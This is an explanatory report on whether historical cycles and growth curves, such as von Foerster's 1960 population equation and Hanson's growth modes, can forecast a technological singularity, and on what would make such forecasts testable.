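# Can historical cycles predict how a technological singularity would turn out, and what would count as a test?

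## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future in which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI) that improves AI, speeds up change far beyond anything on record. There are no past singularities to learn from, but there is a long record of other upheavals, such as the rise and fall of empires and the faster economic growth that came with farming and later industry. Several authors have used that record to forecast when a singularity might come, or how it might end for the people living through it. This report asks whether any patterns in the record hold information about advanced AI. The answer depends largely on what an author means by a pattern, a singularity and an end, and authors use all three terms loosely.

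### Cycles, trends and single events

A historical cycle is a claimed repeating sequence in the history of societies, such as growth, crisis and recovery. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, gives an early example from the historian Ibn Khaldun, who argued in 1377 that a young society has strong solidarity, which fades as its leaders grow remote from most of the people. In his account, a more united group from the periphery then takes over and the sequence begins again.

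Trend extrapolation, unlike prediction from cycles, extends a curve fitted to past data into the future without assuming that history repeats. The curve is usually gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. Expecting doubling times to keep getting shorter is an example of trend extrapolation.

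Other authors reason from a single event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked what would happen a month or two after machines became more intelligent than people, and admitted that he had only analogies, mainly the rise of humankind.

These claims can support different forecasts. A cycle includes an outcome, because decline is one of its phases, but the forecast holds only if the new case belongs to the sequence. A trend gives a speed and sometimes a date, but it doesn't show whether people will prosper or die. An analogy may suggest an outcome, but only on the evidence of one past case.

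People living through part of a cycle can mistake it for a trend, because a cyclical history may contain long periods of steady development, each followed by decay, as Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity*. Bostrom himself rejects the cyclical view because the universe had a beginning and humans have not existed long enough to pass through every possible condition. This argument rules out eternal recurrence, in which the whole world returns to an earlier state, but not Ibn Khaldun's cycles, since dynasties can rise and fall many times in a universe of finite age. Cycles and trends can also occur together. Bostrom observes that useful knowledge has tended to accumulate from one generation to the next, and it could continue to accumulate while individual states rise and fall.

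The best-known modern theories of historical cycles predate forecasts about AI. In *The Decline of the West* (1918–1922), Oswald Spengler treated civilisations as organisms that age and die. In *A Study of History* (1934–1961), Arnold Toynbee argued that the creative minority which solves a society's problems becomes one that only imposes rules, until the society disintegrates. Neither predicted a measured quantity with a deadline and a probability, so nobody can score their theories. Peter Turchin at least gave dates when he forecast political instability for 2010–2020.

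### Constant, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Forecasts from trends depend on the shape of the curve, which is easiest to see from successive doubling times. For example, three imaginary economies might each grow from size 1 today to size 2 in ten years.

An economy of size 1 that doubles in ten years could then grow in three ways. With constant growth, it adds 0.1 every year, so the next doubling, from 2 to 4, takes twenty years and the one after that takes forty. With exponential growth, it grows by the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes ten years. With hyperbolic growth, its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. The rate doubles each time the economy doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before: ten years, then five, then two and a half.

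| Size reached | Constant growth | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 30 | year 20 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 70 | year 30 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 150 | year 40 | year 18.75 |
| 1,024 | year 10,230 | year 100 | year 19.98 |

In the hyperbolic column, the doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on never add up to more than 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, meaning that the quantity in the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. The population equation that three researchers published in 1960 has one on 13 November 2026.

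A single formula covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. In Roodman's notation, the yearly increase of a quantity *y* is *s* × *y*^(1+*B*), where *s* sets the pace and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Growth is exponential if *B* is 0 and hyperbolic in the strict sense if *B* is 1. With *B* at 1, *s* at 0.05 and a starting size of 1, the formula gives the right-hand column of the table. Values of *B* between 0 and 1 also lead to infinity, but later. At *B* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so if the first again takes ten years, the quantity reaches infinity after about 34 years. The wider term superexponential growth covers every case in which the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, including some in which the rate rises too slowly for the quantity to reach infinity by any date.

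*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a much-cited explanation of hyperbolic growth by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer assumes that output per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. He also assumes that more people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth. The first assumption stopped describing rich countries long ago, which matters for anyone extrapolating the curve.

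Economists have often rejected such equations because they reach infinity, and have chosen formulas for the growth of knowledge that rule this out in advance. Sandberg objects that a highly simplified model may fit the present and the near future well and then stop applying as other factors come in. That seems right, but if the equation fails before its singular date, the date is no longer a forecast of anything, and the author has to say what happens instead.

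### What "singularity" means

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including a horizon beyond which nobody can predict and the moment when growth begins to slow. We need to distinguish only three for forecasts based on history.

One is the finite-time singularity just described. It is a property of an equation, and no physical quantity can follow the equation all the way to the singularity.

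Another is a sharp rise in economic growth. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, report that US output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. At that rate, living standards double about every 37 years. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and total output grows by 15% a year, doubling in about five years. That would be unprecedented for a leading economy, but it would still be ordinary exponential growth if the rate then held steady.

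Economic theory allows a wider range of outcomes than these two numbers. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that in standard growth models AI could lower the growth rate, raise it permanently in a single step, as the Industrial Revolution did, or make it rise without limit. They divide the last case into a "Type I growth explosion", in which growth accelerates forever but output is finite at every date, and a "Type II" explosion, in which output goes to infinity in finite time.

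The meaning most closely tied to AI is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human in all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can, and those could design better ones still. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge adopted the argument in 1993 and made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches. He allowed for several routes to superhuman intelligence, including large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

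The feedback in Good's argument does not guarantee an explosion. Bostrom notes that designers make the easiest improvements first, and each later one may demand more intelligence than the last. An explosion occurs only if intelligence rises faster than the difficulty of raising it. Whether it would is the same question for minds as the size of *B* in the growth formula is for economies, and past GWP data may not be enough to answer it.

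An intelligence explosion also need not show up promptly in the economy. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects "weak links", the parts of production that improve slowly, to hold it back. He points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. So a forecaster who finds a singularity in an equation still has to show that the economy would have one too, and that it would be connected with machine intelligence.

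### Four ways it could turn out

This report considers four outcomes: lasting acceleration, levelling off, collapse and extinction. They roughly match Bostrom's four families of scenarios, which he calls posthumanity, plateau, recurrent collapse and extinction.

Under lasting acceleration, technology and output keep growing fast enough to change the human condition completely. Bostrom warns against calling this progress, because greater capability does not by definition make things better. He also separates two claims that believers in a singularity tend to conflate: that the transition will be abrupt, and that it will come within a few decades. An abrupt transition could still be a thousand years away.

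The standard curve for growth that levels off is the logistic, which begins almost exactly like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Sandberg's example is knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts. Someone on the early part of the curve cannot be sure from past data alone that a ceiling exists. Vinge wrote that if nobody could automate the design of ever more complex hardware, computing performance would level off in the early 2000s, leaving people with some very powerful machines, a golden age and an end of progress.

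Collapse needs a definition before anyone can count cases of it. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, with signs such as weaker central control, less specialised work and less trade. Roman adopts this definition. Other authors look at population or the fall of a government, and their thresholds differ. Whatever the threshold, every recorded collapse was local, as Bostrom stresses, and other advanced societies could continue where the failed one left off. The record therefore contains no breakdown of a worldwide civilisation, the event that matters most here.

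Bostrom also argues against endless cycles of global collapse and recovery. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or a permanent advance beyond the pattern, the cycles will almost certainly stop eventually, unless that chance shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next. If the chance is 10% per cycle, the pattern has about a 12% chance of lasting twenty cycles. So a cycle that describes many societies over some centuries may still be a poor guide to the long-run fate of humanity.

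Human history can't include an example of human extinction, because anyone studying it belongs to a species that has survived so far. Vinge thought extinction was a real possibility after a singularity, and suggested that it might not be the most frightening one.

A date or a growth rate does not determine which of these outcomes would occur. Roodman's model projects that GWP will go to infinity, and he interprets this same projection in two ways. Output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or the human system may implode because economic activity has destroyed something it depends on, such as natural resources. One outcome can also follow another, such as extinction after acceleration, so a forecast must specify when to assess the outcome.

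### What makes a forecast testable

Most forecasts from history attempt an outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar past cases rather than from the details of the present one. A builder takes an inside view by estimating the length of a job from the plans and the crew, and an outside view by looking up how long the last thirty such jobs took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that adding outside views to inside ones improves accuracy, and Roodman cites them to justify modelling the whole of economic history. For the world economy, the inside view is the more conservative of the two, which reverses the usual pattern. It points to growth of 2.5% a year or less, based on slowing population growth and steady growth in rich countries, while Roodman's outside view predicts explosive growth.

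A reference class is the set of past cases that an outside view treats as similar. The class is fairly clear for the builder, but less so for advanced AI. AI could be grouped with electricity and the computer, which changed the growth rate of US living standards little, with farming and industry, which raised growth permanently, or with the evolution of humans, which was bad for many other species. Each choice yields a different forecast, and the historical data do not settle which is correct. Much of the disagreement among the forecasts is about which class to use.

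Even a sensible reference class can produce a forecast that is no better than a guess, so forecasters compare their models with a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change". A model shows skill only where its forecast differs from the baseline and proves more accurate. For US living standards, the natural baseline is another quarter-century of growth at 1.9% a year. Wynne and Derr chart this baseline beside a benign singularity and an extinction, and see little empirical evidence that would justify putting much weight on either extreme.

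An out-of-sample test checks a model against data that were not available to the person who built it. The three imaginary economies show why this is necessary. Suppose a historian has only rough records for year 0 and year 10. All three equations fit them perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for any of them. Their predictions differ at year 15, when the equation for constant growth gives a size of 2.5, the exponential about 2.8 and the hyperbolic 4. The historian can use a fresh measurement from that year to tell them apart, provided he or she wrote the predictions down beforehand and did not adjust the curve after seeing the result.

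To be scored, a forecast needs a quantity that others can measure, a date by which to measure it, a probability, and a rival forecast with a different probability. For example, a forecaster could give an 80% probability that the economy will have passed size 3.5 by year 15, while a believer in exponential growth would give 10%. The claim that civilisation is nearing a turning point can't be scored because it includes none of the four.

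Good's and Vinge's forecasts are partly testable. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. His forecast had a date and a rough probability, and it failed. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not ended, but he gave no numerical probability, and people can disagree about what counts as greater. Both forecasts were about when such intelligence would arrive. Vinge also wrote that the human era would end shortly afterwards, but he gave no measure by which anyone could check this.

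## The 1960 equation that set doomsday for 13 November 2026

Good and Vinge gave only rough dates for superhuman machines. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Mora and Amiot (1960) gave an exact day for a different kind of singularity. Their five-page article in *Science*, *Doomsday*, used an equation for population growth to calculate that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The forecast extrapolates a trend, not a cycle, and concerns people rather than machines. It is still relevant because later authors fitted the same kind of curve to world output, and because the date has passed, so the forecast can be checked over its full period.

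### How the equation works

The derivation starts from a population with unlimited food and no enemies. The yearly growth per person, *a*, is births per person minus deaths per person over the year. A population of *N* people grows by *a* × *N* a year, and if *a* never changes, it grows exponentially.

Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. When *a* falls in a straight line, the population follows the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the reverse for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a large population may act almost like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The authors therefore let growth per person rise with population:

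*a* = *a*₀ × *N*^(1/*k*)

Here *a*₀ and *k* are constants, which they estimated from data. Multiplying by *N* gives the growth of the whole population per year, d*N*/d*t*:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀ × *N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

This has the same form as Roodman's growth formula, with his *B* equal to 1/*k*. To solve it, divide both sides by *N*^(1 + 1/*k*) and integrate over time, which gives:

*N*^(−1/*k*) = (*a*₀/*k*) × (*t*₀ − *t*)

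The right-hand side shrinks steadily as the date *t* advances, and reaches zero when *t* equals *t*₀. The left-hand side is 1 divided by a power of *N*, so it can reach zero only if *N* is infinite. Rearranging the equation gives the population at any earlier date:

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

*K* is a constant that combines *a*₀ and *k*. The authors called *t*₀ "doomsday" and wrote that the population would annihilate itself on that date, but the algebra gives only the date.

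The solution also implies that the yearly growth rate is *k* divided by the number of years left, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The time the population needs to double is a fixed fraction of the time left, 1 − 2^(−1/*k*), which is about 0.50 with the authors' estimate of *k*, 0.990. A scanned copy of the article has 0.445, which doesn't agree with the authors' own formula and may be a printing or scanning error. The equation supports 0.50, because in 1958 there were about 69 years left, and its population doubles over the next 35 years but not over the next 31.

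### The fit to two thousand years of estimates

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, out of encyclopedias, almanacs and the work of demographers. They discarded any that seemed to be copies of one another. They then used least squares, a method that chooses the constants which make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. This gave:

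- *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- *K* = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- *k* = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. Because *k* is so close to 1, the equation gives a world population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before doomsday.

The predicted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Reporter Alice Gibbs's article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of day a joke and points to the margin of 5.5 years on either side, from 2021 to 2032. That margin measures how precisely the data determine the date if the equation is true. It doesn't account for the possibility that population would stop following the equation, as it later did.

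Von Foerster and colleagues thought the extrapolation was modest because it went only 4% beyond the last observation in calendar time. They also claimed that, with the equation and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The length of this extrapolation is better measured in population doublings than in years. On the 1960 curve, population rose from about 95 million at the time of Christ to 2.7 billion in 1958, which is fewer than five doublings. In the 69 years left before doomsday, the curve doubles infinitely many times. The claim of an endless series of doublings therefore rested on evidence from fewer than five, and the early part of that evidence consisted of rough estimates.

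The starting point also matters. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in an essay for *Science* in October 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Charlemagne's supposed success therefore depends on the assumption that he used the later data and already had the right equation.

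"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also playfully runs the curve backwards. The curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper concedes that the assumption of communicating humans loses its meaning that far back, but it does not apply the same caution to the last few decades before doomsday.

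### Warning or forecast?

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people. Time (1960) reported that he was using the equation as an attention-getting illustration of where accelerating growth leads. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would hold the number of people constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. One method it suggests is heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

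The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether the article was a dire warning, a satire of post-war fears about population or a mathematical parlour trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and in print he always presented the article as serious. His private papers show that he and his co-authors first planned to say humanity would "choke" to death, then settled on "squeezed".

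The article made a forecast that can be scored, although its subtitle says only what will happen *if* growth continues as before. That conditional statement would not be refuted if growth changed. But in the text, the authors wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that technology would almost certainly keep feeding people for at least three more generations. They meant the infinity as a warning but presented the curve leading up to it as an empirical regularity, so the curve can be checked against what happened.

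### Thirty years of success, then failure

The first reactions were hostile. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), *Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusions. Von Foerster wrote a harsh rebuttal to one letter before learning that the letter was a joke.

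*Papers on World Population*, by the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby, lists the letters of 1961, the authors' reply of 1962 and two later checks in the same journal. The checks are James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

Today's figures support Umpleby. The table compares the equation's values for the start of each year with current United Nations (UN) estimates, rounded to the nearest 100 million. The last column gives the yearly growth rate the equation requires at that point.

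| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.4% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 3.6% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

The authors plotted the 1958 population but left it out of their calculations, so it serves as a small out-of-sample test. By 1975 there were about 13% more people than the equation gives. In 1987 the world passed five billion, against 4.7 billion on the curve. MacEachern estimates that population began to fall below the curve in about 1993, halfway to doomsday. Birchenall finds that the curve had earlier come closer than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

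This record is less impressive when compared with a simple exponential model. Starting from 2.9 billion people in 1958 and growing by 1.8% a year, roughly the rate at the time by today's estimates, the model gives 3.9 billion in 1975 and 6.0 billion in 1999. Both figures are closer to the actual population than the equation's. Its figure for 2020, 8.8 billion, is too high, but by far less than the equation's. The comparison isn't fair, because the 1.8% rate was chosen with hindsight. But it does show that three decades of good results were not enough to tell hyperbolic growth from exponential growth, and only hyperbolic growth leads to a doomsday.

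The growth rate showed the forecast failing while the population total still seemed to confirm it. Under the equation, the rate had to keep rising, but it peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, three years after the article appeared. Population ran ahead of the curve because the equation requires growth of only 1.6% for 1963. Actual growth then slowed while the required rate climbed, reaching 2.3% by about 1984. This is why some writers, looking at the rate, say the equation failed in the early 1960s, while others, looking at the total, say it failed in the 1990s. Cohen prefers the earlier date, remarking in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

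When the day came, newspapers treated it as a curiosity. NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) compared the actual population of about 8.2 billion with the 131 billion that the formula gives for mid-2025. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) describes how the BBC asked her to explain the article on the radio the evening before. A research institute in Vienna, von Foerster's home city, had planned a "doomsday conference" for the day. The prediction's margin of error extends to 2032, but it can be judged now. Yearly growth had fallen below 1% by 2020, as Observator News' *Sfârșitul lumii, vineri 13 noiembrie 2026* notes, and it would have to be many times higher for the population to be heading for infinity in 2032.

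### Why the curve stopped fitting

An equation can fit for centuries because it describes a real mechanism, then fail when part of that mechanism changes. Michael Kremer's 1993 account of hyperbolic growth helps identify which part changed here. He describes a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, better ideas produce more food from the same land, and more food supports more people.

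The third link could never have held all the way to infinity. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev points out in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that biology limits the number of children a woman can have. The equation's growth rate for January 2026, 114% a year, would need more than one birth a year for every person alive, including men and infants. Ediev adds that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once most children survive, further falls in child mortality can add little growth.

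But population left the curve long before it reached any biological limit. When technology improves faster than people can multiply, the surplus makes them richer instead of more numerous, and in many countries richer people chose to have fewer children. Births per woman fell even as food and survival kept improving. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for that choice. It reversed the third link, so that extra output tended to lead to fewer children instead of more.

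The authors asked for a birth rate of about half the 1960 level, and the actual rate is now slightly below half. No central authority set it, although some governments tried to limit births. Ediev notes that people almost everywhere say they want about two children, so the "peoplo-stat" already existed to some extent.

Sources disagree about whether global fertility has fallen below the level at which each generation replaces itself. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that found it probably has, while Nautilus, citing the World Bank, puts fertility just above that level. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Of the four outcomes in the previous section, this is closest to levelling off.

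Birchenall warns against extending the new trend as confidently as von Foerster extended the old one. As a joke, he applies Japan's current natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole world and predicts that the planet will be empty on 5 May 3108. (A constant loss at that rate would leave about two million people by then.) He thinks the mathematics of 1960 was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing demographic phase as a universal law.

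The forecast's failure does not refute the first two links. Ediev finds the historical fit exceptional from 1600 to about 1950 and thinks it may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge. If so, a return to accelerating growth depends on whether something other than children can complete the loop.

### Could AI complete the loop again?

The essayist Scott Alexander has argued that AI could bring back accelerating growth. The world economy's doubling times grew shorter for most of history, then stopped shortening around 1960. He links this to population growth, which peaked at about the same time. In the old economy, more output meant more food, which meant more people and so more inventors. Industrial economies turned output into machines instead, and a tractor can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything. Rich societies can still move more of their people into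 research, but that share can't go above 100%. Alexander concludes that, without a reliable way to turn money into researchers, growth settled at a steady rate and the singularity implied by the old trend was cancelled.

An AI system that can do research would provide such a way. Money would buy computers to run more artificial researchers, and their discoveries would raise output, which would pay for more computers. The systems would not have to be much more intelligent than people, because the old loop required only more people, not more intelligent ones. The limit that stopped the population curve would not apply to artificial researchers, since factories can increase production faster than people can have children.

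The argument depends on three demanding conditions. AI systems would have to replace human researchers rather than merely assist them, or the number of humans would still limit the pace of research. Extra spending would have to keep buying extra research, without being limited by shortages of chips, electricity or experimental equipment. The discoveries would also have to raise output across the economy, where the weak links that Jones describes could limit their effect.

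Even all this would not be enough if ideas become harder to find. Suppose that the number of artificial researchers doubles each time output doubles. If the next improvement is always equally hard to find, growth speeds up with every doubling and is hyperbolic. If each doubling of output also makes further improvements twice as hard to find, the additional researchers only keep the growth rate constant, so growth is exponential and there is no singular date. Alexander expects that some other bottleneck would eventually appear, though he thinks things could become very strange first.

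His evidence for a break in 1960 also calls for caution, because he plots the economy's doubling times against the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. If he counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, the latest points would be closer together and the break would look less sharp. The slowdown in population growth is well established, but the claim that the economy had been heading for infinity in the early twenty-first century depends partly on how one draws the chart.

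The population record can't show whether AI would meet these conditions. All 24 estimates come from a world in which new researchers had to be born, so they don't show how much research a given amount of money would buy from machines. Birchenall is also cautious about AI forecasts, arguing that today's rates of progress may be real and have large effects without being the start of endless acceleration.

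## Robin Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Growth can speed up without heading for infinity if it jumps from one steady rate to a faster one. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides human history into the growth modes of hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval until a mode more than a hundred times faster replaces it. Hanson calculated in May 2000 that if the pattern continues, the next mode will double the world economy every week or two.

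Hanson's pattern is partly a cycle and partly a trend. It repeats a long stretch of steady growth followed by a jump, but unlike Ibn Khaldun's cycle of dynasties, it has no phase of decline.

### Fifty-four points over two million years

Hanson used total output rather than population, which von Foerster had used, because wealth has grown faster than population over the last century or two. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's essay on his later model, nobody before Hanson had looked at output over such a long span.

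Economists had estimates of world output for only the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long extended them further back by working from population. Most people in the past lived near subsistence, where income per person changed little, and De Long accounted for the small changes with a simple relation between income and population growth. Hanson expresses the result as the number of people that world output could have supported at subsistence.

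An early output figure is therefore little more than a population estimate converted into other units. The estimates back to 10,000 BC come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes their method as "educated guess-work" and finds a similar approach in all six population datasets it considers.

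For the years before 10,000 BC, more than 99% of the period, Hanson had two population estimates. Genetic evidence suggested about 10,000 people in 2 million BC, and another estimate gave half a million, which he placed at 750,000 BC. These two alone imply a doubling time of about 221,000 years, close to what his models later produced for the hunting mode. Two estimates can't show that growth between them was steady, and the geneticists claimed only that they could not reject exponential growth.

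Hanson added an older mode, the growth of animal brains, from the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brains doubled in size every 34 million years, for 550 million years. He included this mode for comparison and conceded that it isn't obviously growth in output.

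### Two ways to join the modes

The simpler of his two models adds exponentials. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 860 years, while a new sector of size 1 doubles every 15 years. At first the sector makes no visible difference to the total. After ten doublings, or 150 years, its size is 1,024, and soon the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's pace.

A sum of four exponentials fits the data well by eye, and a sum of three fits visibly worse. The extra exponential doubles every 58 years and doesn't correspond to any familiar era. Hanson thinks the fit needs it only because a plain sum makes the transition to industry too abrupt.

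His other model uses three exponentials and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old term *x* and a new term *y* with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. If *a* is very large, the result is the bigger of the two terms, so the economy switches at once. As *a* falls towards 0, the transition takes longer. Modes replace each other when *a* is above 1, as hunting and farming do when they compete for land and labour, and help each other when it is below 1, as when better farming frees workers for industry. In the best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry, which makes the first transition sharp and the second very slow.

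| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 155 |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 |
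| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES model, which he prefers. The best hyperbolic curve has an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. These percentages are hard to interpret because he fitted logarithms and does not explain how he calculated the errors. If they are errors in the logarithm, the errors in output itself are much larger. When output is 100 million, for example, an error of 1.8% in its logarithm puts the model off by a factor of about 1.4. Hanson's models are also more flexible, with eight adjustable constants each, compared with three for a hyperbola like von Foerster's. Researchers still dispute whether growth came in steps or accelerated smoothly, as in Roodman's model.

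### From 6.3 years to two weeks

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that its speed-up will come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. In the CES model, output in the industry mode doubles every 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Dividing this by the earlier speed-ups of about 250, 155 and 145 gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year.

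The estimate Hanson called "remarkably precise" gets its precision from the choice of model. The three answers are close together, but the sum of exponentials fits almost equally well, and that model's four speed-ups give doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The CES figures also rest on only two transitions between economies, plus one from animal brains to human hunters.

Hanson estimated the arrival date in a similar way, by asking when industry will have lasted as long as an earlier mode. He measured length in doublings of output rather than years, and for the CES model he counted them in two ways. One count includes all the growth industry has added to what farming alone would have produced. The other includes only doublings after industry becomes dominant in 2020.

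| Industry lasts as long as | Sum | CES, all added growth | CES, growth after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 58-year mode | 1963 | – | – |
| farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| brain growth | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

The 2067 date in the last column, for example, assumes that the mode after farming lasts for as many doublings as farming did. In this model, farming dominated from 4856 BC to 2020, or about 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. At 6.3 years each, the same number of doublings takes about 48 years from 2020.

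Three of the dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had passed before Hanson published them. This doesn't refute the model, because each date is based on one sample from a range of possible lengths and is not a forecast. It means only that industry has outlasted some earlier modes. In the first CES count, though, industry has outlasted both earlier economies, and the only date still ahead comes from the growth of animal brains. Hanson forecast a new mode within the next century, and that forecast cannot fail before about 2100.

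A new growth mode might arrive with little warning. In one case Hanson worked through, a mode with a 2.3-week doubling time first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040.

### Checking the model against later data

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. World output grew 37-fold over that period. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but the CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold because it put industry's takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. The CES model's doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that the models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates. The test was only partly out of sample, since he already knew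 the twentieth-century data when he chose the equations.

The years since 2000 are a fairer test. With Hanson's fitted constants, the CES model predicts that output would grow by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, while a steady 15-year doubling time gives 2.4. Roodman puts the actual factor at 2. Both models overestimated growth, and the preferred CES model was again further off.

The 6.3-year doubling time is a bigger problem, because it amounts to growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hal Finney, a member of the same mailing list, questioned it in March 2000. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, answered that the economy was still in the middle of the transition, when growth is only half of what it will be at the end, so a 15-year doubling time was consistent with the model. That is true, but with *a* at 0.094, growth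 would not reach 90% of its final rate until about 2230, long after all the CES dates for the next mode. The two-week forecast therefore starts from a growth rate that the industrial economy would never reach.

Near-term forecasts also give the CES model little support. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep rising fast but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. The CES model gives about 6% growth for 2040, before any new mode arrives.

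The takeover date of 2020 is also hard to interpret. If the old mode is farming and the new one is industry, industry should have overtaken farming long before 2020. Hanson accepts that much of the non-farming economy would have to count as part of the old mode. He suggests that the new mode might be organised science, since the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750.

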